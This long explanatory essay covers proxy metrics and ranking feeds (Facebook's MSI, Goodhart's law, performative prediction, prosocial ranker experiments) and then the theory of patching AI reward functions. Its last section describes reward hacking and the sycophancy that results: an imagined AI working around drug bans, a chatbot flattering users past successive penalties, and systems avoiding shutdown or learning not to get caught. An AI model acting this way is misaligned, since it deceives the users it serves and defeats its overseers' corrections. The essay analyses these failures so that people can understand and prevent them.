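If the platform shows the top 145 posts, their average value is 8.4, compared with 5.5 for posts picked at random. If it shows only the top 50, all of them are overrated and their average value is 5.5, the same as for random posts. A feed is closer to the second case, because people see only the top of a list of a thousand or more candidates.

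The damage depends on how large the largest errors are. If values and errors both followed bell curves of the same width, a post scoring 4 points above average would be 2 points better than average, so picking the top scorers would still help. But El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that when very large gaps between measure and goal are common enough, pushing the measure higher can work against the goal. Facebook's billion-point posts are a likely example. Unless they were millions of times as valuable as ordinary posts, nearly all of their score was error.

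In *extremal* cases, a relationship that holds for ordinary items fails for unusual ones. A dozen comments under a friend's photo are probably a good sign, but many of the 16,000 under BuzzFeed's post about white people were part of a fight. Facebook's staff chose the weight on comments partly by asking people what feedback they found meaningful, but few people ever receive 16,000 comments.

*Causal* failures occur when a company raises the proxy but the goal doesn't improve, because some other factor had caused the correlation between them. Zuckerberg had defended MSI by noting that interaction with other people correlates with well-being. Cunningham and colleagues cite a leaked 2018 survey of 100,000 people that compared users under the new ranking with a group that had spent six months without it. The survey found no difference in general well-being, and one that large should have detected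 all but a very small benefit.

In another test that year, MSI led 0.5 percent more people to report the highest level of satisfaction with Facebook. This is hard to reconcile with the surveys from the summer of 2018, in which many users said their feeds had become worse. Perhaps feeds got worse for everyone, including the people who still had the old ranking.

The last variety, *adversarial*, involves other people with goals of their own. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story, possibly a legend, that British officials in India paid a bounty for dead cobras, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. Facebook users did something similar when they left single-character comments to raise a post's ranking.

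Facebook's blanket demotion of sensitive topics fits none of the four well. It showed people less politics, as its designers intended, but many people had wanted to see some of the posts it demoted.

### Publishers and parties change what they make

Paying people according to a proxy can do damage even when nobody cheats. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study an employer who can measure only part of a worker's job. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents feared that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking.

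In the model, the worker spends effort $t_1$ on a task that the employer cannot measure and $t_2$ on one that it can. The cost to the worker, $C(t_1+t_2)$, depends only on total effort. The employer sees a noisy signal $x$ of the measured task and pays

$$w=\alpha x+\beta$$

where $\beta$ is a fixed wage and $\alpha$ is the bonus rate. People don't mind working up to a point, so with $\alpha=0$ the worker still puts in some hours and divides them as the employer asks. With any positive $\alpha$, an hour on the measured task earns a bonus, while an hour on the other costs the same and earns nothing. The worker therefore sets $t_1=0$. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured task, the best contract pays a flat wage, even when the measured task is valuable and easy to measure.

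Suppose a publisher's value to readers is the hours it spends on reporting multiplied by the hours it spends on presentation. On a flat wage, the publisher works eight hours, four on each, for a value of 16. If it is paid by the comment, it may work ten hours but spend them all on presentation, for a value of zero.

Real publishers also care about their reputations and subscribers, so they don't stop reporting altogether. But Facebook's internal evidence suggests a shift in the direction the model predicts. Besides the Polish party that made its posts more negative, Hagey and Horwitz report that some European parties told Facebook they had changed their policy positions to do better on the platform. If that is accurate, the formula affected parties' policy positions as well as their tone.

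The model also helps explain why YouTube's change worked better against the problem it originally targeted. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that rewarding a measured task does less harm, and can even help, when doing that task makes the unmeasured one easier instead of competing with it. A video usually has to deliver some of what its title promised to keep someone watching for six minutes, whereas a post can start a quarrel without containing any reporting.

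A platform cannot copy the flat wage exactly, because even a chronological feed rewards people who post often. But it can reduce the reward for a task that competes with the one it wants, which Holmstrom and Milgrom treat as a substitute for rewarding the desired task directly. Facebook did this in 2021 when it stopped giving political posts points for predicted comments.

*Performative prediction* describes a similar loop from the side of the machine-learning model. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that expects a borrower to default, charges a higher interest rate, and so makes default more likely. They write $\theta$ for the model's settings and $D(\theta)$ for the data that people produce once the model is in use. The model's real average error is then

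$$PR(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

where $\ell$ is the error on one case $Z$. The difficulty is that $\theta$ appears twice, because changing the model also changes the data. Companies usually respond by retraining on whatever the last version produced:

$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

Suppose combative posts draw 4 more comments than calm ones. For each extra comment the model predicts, authors sharpen their combative posts enough to draw half a comment more. Successive versions of the model predict gaps of 4, 6, 7, 7.5 and so on, approaching 8. At 8 the predictions are accurate and retraining changes nothing, but the gap has doubled. Perdomo and colleagues call such a point *performatively stable* and prove that retraining reaches one if people respond mildly enough to the model and the error function is well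 behaved. If the sharpening drew more than one further comment for each one predicted, the gap would grow without limit.

A model can predict accurately while the feed it ranks gets worse. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that social events can always be predicted accurately, no matter how much the predictions influence the outcome, but also shows that such predictions are often undesirable. Better forecasts of comments would not have fixed MSI, because the problem was how much weight Facebook gave comments in the ranking.

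*CHASE* (2026) simulated adaptation to a ranking that never changes. One language model ranked documents, a second repeatedly rewrote them to rank higher, and a third judged their quality. Over successive rounds, the features that the ranking favored became less closely aligned with quality, though the pattern varied a lot among the six subject areas. Control runs with arbitrary rewriting helped rule out the possibility that any rewriting would have had the same effect. Human publishers may adapt more slowly than the language models did because they have reputations to protect.

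The recommender also adapts. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) examines a short-video platform's attempt to get people to go to bed. The platform raised the ranking scores of short videos in which celebrities told viewers to rest, between 1 and 5 a.m. and for a random group of users. Late-night use rose by 14.75 percent and total use by 2.18 percent during the campaign week, and use stayed higher for weeks after the boost ended.

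Luo and colleagues think that the system had been showing some of these users too little celebrity content to learn that they liked it, and that the campaign supplied the missing data, so the system began recommending more celebrity content. The increase itself is convincing because users were randomly assigned. The explanation is less certain, but if users had simply enjoyed the reminders, that would not explain the increase in the weeks afterward. The platform changed some scores temporarily and left its objective alone, so the problem came from a temporary patch that generated training data rather than from a bad new objective.

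### Weights that hold other weights in check

OpenAI said ChatGPT became flattering because several promising changes had together weakened a signal that restrained it. The same could happen in a feed. One post outranks another when its weighted predictions add up to a higher total, so the effect of any one weight depends on the others.

Take the earlier example of a scam warning and a post that starts a quarrel. The warning leads by 2 percentage points on predicted reshares and trails by 1 point on predicted comments. It ranks first as long as

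$$0.02\,w_{\text{reshare}}>0.01\,w_{\text{comment}}$$

or whenever the reshare weight is more than half the comment weight. With comments at 30 points, Facebook could have cut reshares from 30 to 16 without changing the order of these two posts. A cut to 14 would have reversed it. An engineer who tested the smaller cut and saw no harm would have learned little about the larger one, and nothing about what would happen if a colleague raised the comment weight the next month.

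Testing every combination is impossible. A formula with 100 terms has 4,950 pairs of terms, and real formulas often have hundreds of terms. Cunningham and colleagues report that finding the weights that best retain users takes many large, long experiments, so platforms can try only a small portion of the possible weights. Even a careful plan can miss interactions between changes. Facebook wanted to learn from its *Big Levers Ranking Experiment* which change "or combination" of changes worked best, but it planned to test each change only on its own. Testing every combination of three changes takes eight groups, including the control.

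Interaction between weights explains less about the other cases. YouTube replaced its main objective in 2012, and the blanket demotion lowered a post's whole score. When Facebook cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero, its data scientists reported less misinformation and no loss of activity, so not every weight limits the effect of something else.

### What launch tests cannot see

Launch tests are short, and some effects take longer to appear or to reverse. A two-week test would have favored the wrong choice at both YouTube and Facebook. After YouTube demoted tabloid videos, watch time was down 0.5 percent at three weeks but later rose, according to Goodrow's account as cited by Cunningham and colleagues. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan describes a Facebook experiment in which extra notifications raised engagement at first but lowered it over a year.

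Running tests for longer doesn't solve the other problem, which is that an A/B test assumes one person's treatment has no effect on anyone else. Statisticians call this the *stable unit treatment value assumption*. It fails when the treated and untreated groups see posts by the same authors. Zheng and Zhao (2025), in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, write the effect a company wants to know as

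$$\tau^{\star}=\mathbb{E}_{D(\pi_1)}[Y(\pi_1)]-\mathbb{E}_{D(\pi_0)}[Y(\pi_0)]$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the old ranking, $\pi_1$ is the new one, and $Y$ is the outcome. $D(\pi)$ is the mix of users, posts and habits that develops when everyone has ranking $\pi$. A test on a fraction $\rho$ of users instead measures

$$\tau_{\text{exp}}(\rho)=\mathbb{E}_{D_\rho}[Y(\pi_1)\mid \text{treated}]-\mathbb{E}_{D_\rho}[Y(\pi_0)\mid \text{control}]$$

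where both groups live in the same mixed world, $D_\rho$.

Suppose a full launch would push a party's posts from 50 to 80 percent negative, as the Polish team estimated for its own posts, and that parties respond in proportion to the share of users with the new ranking. In a test on 5 percent of users, the party's posts would become 51.5 percent negative. But the control group would see posts from the same party, so the test would measure no difference from this change. In a test on half of all users, the posts would become 65 percent negative for both groups, and the test would still show no difference. Comparing tests of different sizes, as Zheng and Zhao recommend, could reveal the shift, because the control group's posts would become more negative as the test grew.

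Zheng and Zhao, who work at the game company Roblox, saw tests underestimate the benefits of some changes. A new thumbnail format showed no clear benefit in tests but did better after launch, perhaps because creators had redesigned their images for it. Some changes to ranking objectives also gained more after launch than before. These cases are evidence that small tests can miss how creators respond to a change. They don't show any hidden harm, but small tests would also miss harm that came from creators' responses.

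The groups can also affect each other through training data. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) gives the example of a test in which the treated group sees more recent posts. That group's clicks on those posts then help train the control group's algorithm, and the two rankings become more alike.

One remedy is to split creators as well as viewers, so that treated viewers see only treated creators. *The Price of Isolation* (2026) notes that Google and LinkedIn have used versions of this design. One drawback is that a viewer in a 5 percent test can see only 5 percent of creators. The design would also be awkward for Facebook, where a random split would separate most people from most of their friends.

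Splitting users into test groups can't isolate a ranking change's effect on public debate. Narayanan points out that if a ranking change harms democracy, it harms people in both groups, as well as people who don't use the platform. Such a harm could drive users away without appearing as a difference between the groups. The same problem limits what can be concluded from the finding that MSI left well-being unchanged, because people who kept the old ranking still saw posts that publishers had written for the new one.

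Interference matters much less for ChatGPT, where one person's conversation rarely changes another's. OpenAI's test failed because it measured what the new reward was already pushing up. Facebook's own research did find the harm from its blanket demotion.

### Profit or too little control

Many critics argue more simply that the companies wanted engagement and weakened any fix that reduced it. MSI was meant from the start to improve well-being and increase comments, but only comments were easy to measure. According to Stepanov, Zuckerberg would not extend the downstream MSI patch if it substantially reduced MSI.

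Narayanan agrees that profit is part of the answer but doubts that it is the whole answer. He argues that bad press has hurt the platforms and that people inside them have tried to do better. He thinks engineers have very little control over what their algorithms do. In 2010 Facebook's formula still had hand-set weights for types of posts, such as photos. By 2018 a machine-learning model had taken over most of those judgments, leaving engineers with a weight for each type of interaction and an adjustment for closeness. James Barnes, a former Facebook employee, similarly told Hagey and Horwitz that the platform had become so complex that the company didn't understand how MSI might backfire.

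But Facebook partly chose to have so few controls. Narayanan himself attributes the shortage to engineers' beliefs that a platform should stay neutral about content and that the algorithm knows best what users want. Neutrality was also politically convenient. Facebook has denied withholding changes to News Feed because of their effect on any one party, but Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin dispute this in *Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash*. Fear of a backlash is not a technical limit, and it isn't quite the same as wanting more engagement.

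Four of Facebook's patches give a rough test, because in each case staff had a control that seemed to work:

| Patch | Cost in engagement | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Remove downstream MSI from more kinds of posts | Feared | Not extended |
| Strongly demote posts rated "bad for the world" | Fewer visits | Weakened |
| Cut "angry" to zero | None found | Adopted after at least a year |
| Remove comment and share points from political posts | Lower use | Adopted |

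The first two decisions fit the commercial explanation well, and a lack of controls cannot account for them. The third does not fit, since a company that cared only about engagement had no reason to delay an improvement that didn't reduce it. The fourth is ambiguous because Facebook accepted a loss, but did so after the Capitol riot, when its reputation was also at stake. Iyer, who worked on such problems at Facebook for more than four years, says the company eventually reduced the effect of comments and shares for all content because its studies had found that this cut bullying reports and views of misinformation. But MSI had already become less useful to the business, so the sacrifice may have been small.

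Ignorance probably explains most of the original mistakes, and commercial caution explains much of the delay in fixing them. Nobody seems to have launched MSI to make politics angrier, but once staff had shown that it did, the company judged several of the fixes by their effect on engagement. OpenAI's case is partly similar. It withdrew the flattering model quickly but later planned to make more use of user signals.

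A better test would need a full list of the patches staff proposed, with each patch's measured effect on harm and engagement, and whether managers approved it. If the commercial explanation is right, we would expect managers to have rejected the patches that reduced engagement more, among those that reduced harm equally. If Narayanan is right, we would expect most proposals to have failed before that decision, because the harm did not fall in tests or came back through another signal. The leaked files cannot settle this because they probably contain more of the disputes than of the quiet approvals.

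Long experiments on the rejected patches would also help. Some patches that seemed bad for business may have been good for it in the long run, like Facebook's penalties for clickbait. Rejecting those would be a measurement error, even if the motive was profit. Other repairs may not hurt the business even in the short run. *Retentive Relevance* describes a survey-based signal that improved engagement, retention and content quality together on a social media platform, though only over a 14-day test. Greed is a poor explanation for a company's failure to look for such signals where they exist.

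## Revisions tested in experiments and what they changed

In randomized experiments, some revisions reduce harm at least slightly, and the platform sometimes loses little by making them. Much of this evidence is recent because, until a few years ago, outsiders could rarely test a change to a feed without the platform's permission.

### The 2020 election experiments

Meta agreed to collaborate with researchers around the 2020 US election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave consenting Facebook and Instagram users a reverse-chronological feed for three months. The users spent much less time on the apps, but their political attitudes did not measurably change.

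Participants on both Facebook and Instagram saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Cunningham and colleagues put the increase in the share of untrustworthy content at 70 percent on Facebook and 20 percent on Instagram. On Facebook, participants also saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences.

This does not mean that ranking by engagement keeps out unreliable sources. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the default feeds also ranked posts partly by quality. A chronological feed removes much of that protection along with the engagement predictions.

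A companion experiment removed reshares from people's feeds. According to the paper's title, listed in Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, reshares "amplify political news but do not detectably affect beliefs or opinions". A third experiment showed people fewer posts from like-minded sources, which did not change their attitudes either.

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, objected that Facebook had changed the default ranking during the study. After the election it introduced temporary emergency measures against false claims of voter fraud, and Guess and colleagues had not accounted for them. Suppose 4.5 percent of an ordinary feed comes from untrustworthy sources, the emergency measures cut this to 3 percent, and the chronological feed shows 5.1 percent. The experiment would report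 a 70 percent rise, but the rise over the ordinary ranking would be only 13 percent. (These figures are invented, and the real measures covered only part of the three months.)

Random assignment still makes the study a fair comparison with the feed Facebook was running at the time. The objection is about whether the results apply to ordinary months, and caution seems warranted there. It may also weaken the finding on attitudes, since a calmer default feed would leave less for the chronological one to improve. The debate continued in letters published under the article and in an exchange with two of its co-authors, González-Bailón and Lazer. *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* objects that none of the original publications explicitly mentioned the emergency measures.

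### Moving hostile posts down on X

Later researchers changed the feed inside the user's own browser, without the platforms' cooperation. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this with 1,256 X users during the 2024 US presidential campaign (*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, 2025).

When a participant opened X's "For You" feed, a browser extension sent the posts to a server. A language model there checked the political posts for eight signs of antidemocratic attitudes or partisan animosity, such as support for partisan violence or opposition to bipartisanship. The server flagged any post with at least four signs. Before the treatment began, flagged posts made up about 11 percent of what participants saw.

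One experiment moved these posts far down the feed, and a parallel one added more of them, each with its own control group. After three days of normal use and a week of treatment, the differences from the control groups were:

| Outcome | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Posts moved or added per user per day | 85.4 | 10.9 |
| Warmth toward the other party, 0 to 100 | +2.11 | −2.48 |
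| Anger while using X, 0 to 100 | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness while using X, 0 to 100 | −3.68 | +4.38 |

The changes in emotion had faded by the survey a day after the experiment. The changes in warmth had not, but a day is too short to show whether they last. The 95 percent confidence interval for the increase in warmth runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, so the true benefit could be close to zero or nearly twice the estimate. The two experiments moved opinion in opposite directions, which supports the view that hostile posts are the cause.

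Accounts differ on whether cleaner feeds reduced engagement. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the study, found no significant change in time on X, reposts or likes. According to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, the published version reports that people with cleaner feeds spent less time on X and gave fewer likes. In the earlier version, people with cleaner feeds also liked a smaller share of posts, 4.15 percent against 4.96 percent in the control group, so the disagreement is probably about statistical significance, and a small drop in engagement seems more likely than none.

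### Five rankers on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to Facebook, Reddit and X for about six months, from September 2024 to February 2025. The 9,386 participants were US adults who did at least 30 percent of their social media use on a computer. The browser extension sent the first few dozen posts or comments on a page to a server, which could reorder, remove or add items. All feeds, including the control group's, went through the server with the same half-second delay, so a slower feed could not explain any difference between groups.

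Each treated participant got one of five ranking algorithms, or "rankers", on all three platforms. The team chose the first two itself, and judges picked the other three from entries to a competition:

- *Uprank Bridging* moved up posts and comments that a classifier rated high on six qualities: reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity.
- *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* did the same but subtracted points for qualities such as insults, fearmongering and moral outrage.
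- *Challenging Stereotypes* replaced political posts with ideologically surprising ones, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democratic politician.
- *Diverse Approval* replaced political and social posts with ones that a language model expected both average Republicans and average Democrats to find valuable.
- *Add News* inserted posts from 95 reliable outlets of varied politics, matched to the user's interests, up to 15 percent of the feed.

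The second ranker's score is simple enough to write out:

$$\text{score}=B-\tfrac12 M-\tfrac12 T$$

where $B$ is the average of the six good qualities, $M$ measures manipulative rhetoric such as fearmongering and stereotyping, and $T$ measures toxicity. Take a well-argued but insulting post with $B=0.40$, $M=0.30$ and $T=0.20$, and a milder one with 0.30, 0.05 and 0.02. The first ranker puts the insulting post on top. The second scores it 0.15 against 0.265 and reverses the order.

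Across all five rankers combined, an index of affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The index combines people's feelings toward each party with how comfortable they are having friends in it. The table gives each ranker's effect on this index and on an index of users' experiences, both in standard deviations, and on daily minutes of use. Asterisks mark results significant at the 5 percent level.

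| Ranker | Polarization | Experience | Facebook | Reddit | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | −0.19 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042* | −0.016 | −0.37* | −0.22* | +0.48* |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | −0.46* | −0.14 | +0.36* |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | +0.01 | −0.51* |
| Add News | −0.044* | −0.068* | −0.38* | −0.04 | +0.19 |

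Social trust also rose, by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale. Well-being, empathy for the other party, support for partisan violence and knowledge of the news did not measurably change.

The experience index measures whether people had recently made a meaningful connection, learned something useful, or seen something that upset them or seemed bad for the world. It worsened by 0.038 standard deviations overall, mainly because of *Add News* and *Challenging Stereotypes*. Stray and colleagues do not know why, but they suggest it may be because news can be unpleasant and the inserted posts came from accounts people had not chosen to follow. *Add News* reduced polarization the most of any ranker but was also the worst for users' experience. *Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic* reduced polarization almost as much without clearly worsening users' experience.

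In the pooled results, time spent fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook (roughly 7 percent) and 0.20 on Reddit (roughly 11 percent), but rose by 0.32 on X (roughly 11 percent). The changes are small in minutes because average use on these computers was low. The rise on X suggests that X's own ranking was not maximizing the time people spent there.

That finding is less general than it looks. The pooled figures for time are almost identical to those for the two bridging rankers alone, so they probably give little information about the other three. A plain average of the five effects on X would be only +0.13 minutes, and *Diverse Approval* reduced time there by half a minute. People may also have switched between platforms, or between computer and phone, which the extension could not track.

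Bluesky, a smaller social network, lets outsiders build their own feeds, so researchers can control the ranking directly. Northwestern University (2026) reports an eight-week experiment there with 2,000 partisan users. A chronological feed and one that varied how extreme the posts were both exposed people to less contentious content and kept the experience positive, so a calmer feed need not make the experience worse.

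### How much a small effect matters

A fall of 0.027 standard deviations would move a person from the 50th percentile of polarization to about the 49th. On the 100-point scale, people felt about 40 points warmer toward their own party than toward the other one on average, and the rankers narrowed this gap by 1.5 points. Stray and colleagues note that the gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year, so the reduction would undo about two and a half years of growth. That comparison makes the effect sound larger than it is, because each year's growth is also small.

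It is also not certain that the effect is real. The chance of a pooled result this large with no true effect is about 2 percent, which is less impressive given that the team had named ten main outcomes in advance. The 1.5-point change by itself misses the usual 5 percent threshold. On the other side, all five rankers moved the index in the same direction, and Piccardi and colleagues had found a similar effect with a different ranker. (The two results are not quite the same thing. Piccardi and colleagues measured warmth toward the other party, whereas about half of the change in the later study seems to come from people cooling toward their own.)

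Other ways of reducing partisan hostility have larger effects, averaging 5.4 points in a review that Stray and colleagues cite. But most are one-time exercises whose effects may fade, while a platform can apply a ranking to everyone indefinitely. Stray and colleagues expect a full launch to do more than their experiment did, because it would cover phones and reward publishers for constructive posts.

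They may be right about phones, but incentives for publishers could go either way. Nobody was writing posts to rank well under these rankers during the experiment. Once a platform adopted one, publishers would learn what its classifiers label as compassion or a personal story. Some would become more constructive, and others would add a touching anecdote to the same attack.

### What surveys and quality signals have achieved

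Companies' own tests tend to show larger effects on what people see than on how they feel. In 2020, before adopting the approach more widely, Facebook ran a 15-day test that ranked political posts partly by predicted answers to its "worth your time" survey. Views of misinformation fell by 12 percent, according to documents that Cunningham and colleagues collected.

Negative feedback also helped. People rarely give it, but in 2022 Facebook used signals such as taps on the X in a post's corner to predict dislikes. When the ranking included that prediction, "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8 to 10 percent. Survey answers improved by 3.3 percent on whether posts were worth people's time and by 4.3 percent on whether posts led to useful political discussions.

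A third signal is approval from people who usually disagree, the idea behind *Diverse Approval*. A 2020 internal Facebook study found that comments that engaged a politically diverse audience tended to be of much higher quality. The weak result for *Diverse Approval* does not contradict this, because that ranker used a language model's predictions of who would approve instead of real reactions.

However, a company's choice of question can bias a survey. Cunningham and colleagues report that former Facebook employees have said the company chose its "good for the world" question because the answers matched other measures of misinformation. A company can thus keep rewording a question until the answers support a demotion it already wanted.

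Broad outcomes such as well-being and polarization typically move by less than 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months, whatever the ranking change. Narrow harms are easier to reduce. One platform told the workshop that it could cut unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers but could hardly raise general well-being. When Instagram hid like counts, reports of people comparing themselves unfavorably with others fell by 2 percent, but well-being stayed the same. A company that judged such a change only by well-being would probably discard it.

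### Outcomes, duration and control groups

The more convincing of these tests measured something that the new ranking did not itself reward. *Add News* was meant to increase people's knowledge of public affairs, and it did put more news in their feeds. If the researchers had counted only the news posts shown, they would have reported a success. But their quiz showed no gain in knowledge, while their questions about parties showed a benefit that the designers had not aimed for.

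Platforms can ask users about harmful experiences. Meta has regularly surveyed Facebook and Instagram users about whether they had encountered bullying, misinformation or other problems in the past week. Their answers can reveal harassment that a classifier misses because it lacks information about the history between two people.

An experiment's length matters most when measuring how much a revision reduces use. In an internal Facebook test of a roughly chronological feed in 2018, time spent was down 3 percent after ten days and still falling. In the 2020 experiment, it was 20 percent lower over three months. At Twitter, people the company had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 38 percent fewer posts a day. These experiments differ in other ways, but a short test would clearly have understated the loss.

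Short tests make penalties on low-quality content look worse for use than they are. Facebook's clickbait penalties and YouTube's demotion of tabloid videos both seemed to reduce use at first but later increased it. Facebook's extra notifications seemed to increase use at first but later reduced it. People presumably take time to notice that an app has become more or less worth opening.

Even six months may be too short to show whether an effect lasts. Facebook's clickbait result is known only at one month and at two years, so the reversal could have come at any point in between. Stray and colleagues argue, however, that their results should last because users adjust to a ranking change in about three months.

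None of these reversals would have been visible without a control group that kept the old ranking, because app use also rises and falls with elections, holidays and competing products. The reported benefits of cutting the weight of "angry" to zero are hard to judge partly because no control group is known. Control groups are expensive for outside researchers. Stray and colleagues screened more than 250,000 people and spent over $400,000 on recruitment, but only 3,739 participants answered the final survey. A platform can keep a far larger group on the old ranking without recruiting anyone.

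## Why patching a reward function is hard in theory

In most of these experiments, researchers changed a ranking once and measured the result. Developers of AI systems may change a reward function many times, adding a penalty whenever they notice a new fault. Theory suggests several reasons this can go wrong and a few conditions under which it can work.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

Suppose a system's highest-scoring behavior is harmful, and its developers add a penalty for it. Training now favors the highest-scoring behavior that remains. This is likely to be similar to the harmful one, because whatever made that behavior score well probably applies to similar behaviors too. The standard account of this problem is Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article in an online encyclopedia covering AI safety. A *nearest unblocked strategy* is the behavior outside the new rule that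 is most similar to the forbidden one.

The article imagines an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and takes out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it realizes that heroin would make people happier, so its programmers add a penalty for giving people heroin. The AI switches to cocaine. The programmers then penalize every prohibited drug, and it starts planning to invent a new one. Later it plans to pay humans to administer the drugs, and then to advertise them. After a patch, the AI may become helpful again, so the patch seems to work until the AI is capable enough to find the next option.

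The argument has three preconditions:

1. **The system searches for high reward.** If a patch blocks one behavior, the same search can find another that scores well for the same reason.
2. **The domain is too rich for anyone to list every bad option.** In tic-tac-toe, a designer who forbids the center square can check all the others. Nobody can check every chemical or every possible paragraph.
3. **The reward is not a complete statement of what people value.** Chess is also too rich for anyone to list the bad moves, but a chess program needs no endless patches because the rules define exactly what counts as winning.

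An example shows how patches can fail one after another. A user asks a chatbot about a weak business plan, and the chatbot's reward is a prediction of how highly the user will rate the answer. The figures are invented, and the highest reward in each column is in bold.

| Answer | Value to the user | Original reward | After penalty on praising the plan | After further penalty on praising the user |
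|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the plan brilliant | −5 | **10** | 5 | 5 |
| Calls the user a born entrepreneur | −4 | 9 | **9** | 4 |
| Raises trivial flaws, then predicts success | −6 | 8 | 8 | **8** |
| Explains tactfully why the plan would fail | 8 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Declines to give an opinion | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each penalty takes 5 points from the answer it targets, and each time another form of flattery becomes the top-scoring answer. The user is worse off after the patches than before, at −6 instead of −5, because a plan that seems to have survived criticism is more convincing than one that has only been praised.

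Larger penalties would not help, because taking 5,000 points from "brilliant" would still leave "born entrepreneur" on top. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) found in simulations that exploits often survived patches by adapting to the patches' wording, and that larger penalties delayed exploits more than they prevented them.

A third penalty would be enough if there were only five answers, but a real chatbot can write an enormous number, and many of them may score between 6 and 8. The developers could instead add 5 points for candor at the start, which would put the tactful answer on top with 11. Arbital recommends a similar approach, in which a system works within approved categories of behavior rather than doing anything not yet forbidden. But the developers would need a way to recognize candor, and a classifier for candor would be another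 proxy.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, agreed with most of this in a comment on the article but concluded that reasonable developers would mostly work on something else, because any design of the form "maximize this, but not in these bad ways" was so clearly doomed. That prediction was perhaps too optimistic, since OpenAI added a sycophancy score to the reward for GPT-5. The score is roughly a penalty on one observed fault, although it applies to whole answers and so covers much more than a list of forbidden phrases would.

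### Patch resistance and learning from patches

A problem is *patch-resistant* if most simple fixes would just recreate it somewhere else. Arbital's *Patch resistance* stresses that such a problem may still be solvable, and gives two usual causes. First, some behaviors, such as avoiding being switched off, are useful for almost any goal, so a system prevented from doing them one way has reason to look for another. Second, what people want is complicated. A simple description of it will give the highest score to the wrong outcome, and each patch moves that highest score to a new odd extreme.

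A fuller version of the article, *patch resistant*, gives an example from the history of AI. A burglar alarm suggests a burglar, unless there has just been an earthquake. Researchers who tried to express such reasoning in formal logic kept having to add special cases. Causal models later handled the whole pattern compactly by representing burglars and earthquakes as two possible causes of the alarm. A series of failed patches may therefore be a sign that the developers need a different kind of objective.

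*AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes flaws in the reward from flaws in the training environment, such as software bugs that a system exploits. The boundary is fuzzy, but developers can often fix an environment flaw by correcting the bug, while they usually have to change the reward to fix a reward flaw. Facebook's unlimited post scores were closer to a bug, because a cap could have fixed them whatever the formula rewarded.

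Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, has suggested that a system might learn the general rule behind a series of patches. Suppose a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, then a blue one, then a red one, and each time its owner adds a rule against breaking vases of that color. The robot could infer from what the rules have in common that it should not break any vases. With enough varied patches, it might even work out restrictions that nobody had written down.

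One objection is that the patches fit more than one rule, and the simplest rule is sometimes the wrong one. A system that favors simple explanations should learn "don't break vases" rather than a list of colors. But if people reward a robot by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" is a much simpler goal than everything they mean by good work. People also write patches only for faults they notice, so the patches fit the rule "don't get caught" too. Armstrong himself asked whether a system could learn from patches without simply learning to manipulate people.

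Another problem is that, according to Arbital, probably no set of examples written by humans would cover everything people care about. A robot that has learned about vases may have learned nothing about imprisoning small children. This objection is weaker now that language models learn so much about human preferences from text. A modern model could presumably explain, after one patch, that blue vases matter too. But training may not reinforce a rule even if the model knows it. The chatbot in the table might recognize its mock criticism as flattery, but training would still push it toward that answer because the answer earns 8 points.

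### Which additions leave the best policy unchanged

The formal results mostly concern *policies*, which are rules for choosing an action in each situation. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which changes to a reward leave the best policy as it was. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number is one. They proved that a designer can also add any reward of the form

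$$F(s,a,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $a$ the action and $s'$ the next state. The number $\gamma$ sets how much weight later rewards get. The *potential* $\Phi$ can be any function that gives each state a number.

*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) illustrates the result with a bicycle that has to pass through a row of positions to reach a goal worth 100 points. Each step that doesn't reach the goal loses 1 point. To speed up learning, an engineer adds 3 points for each step toward the goal. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the bicycle gains a point each time it goes forward and back, and it scores highest by never reaching the goal. This happened in a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, in which a simulated bicycle drove in circles around its starting point.

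If the potential rises by 3 at each position and later rewards count fully ($\gamma=1$), a step back loses the 3 points that a step forward gained. A round trip then loses 2 points overall. The bonuses add up to the same total on every route from the start to the goal, so they cannot affect which route is best.

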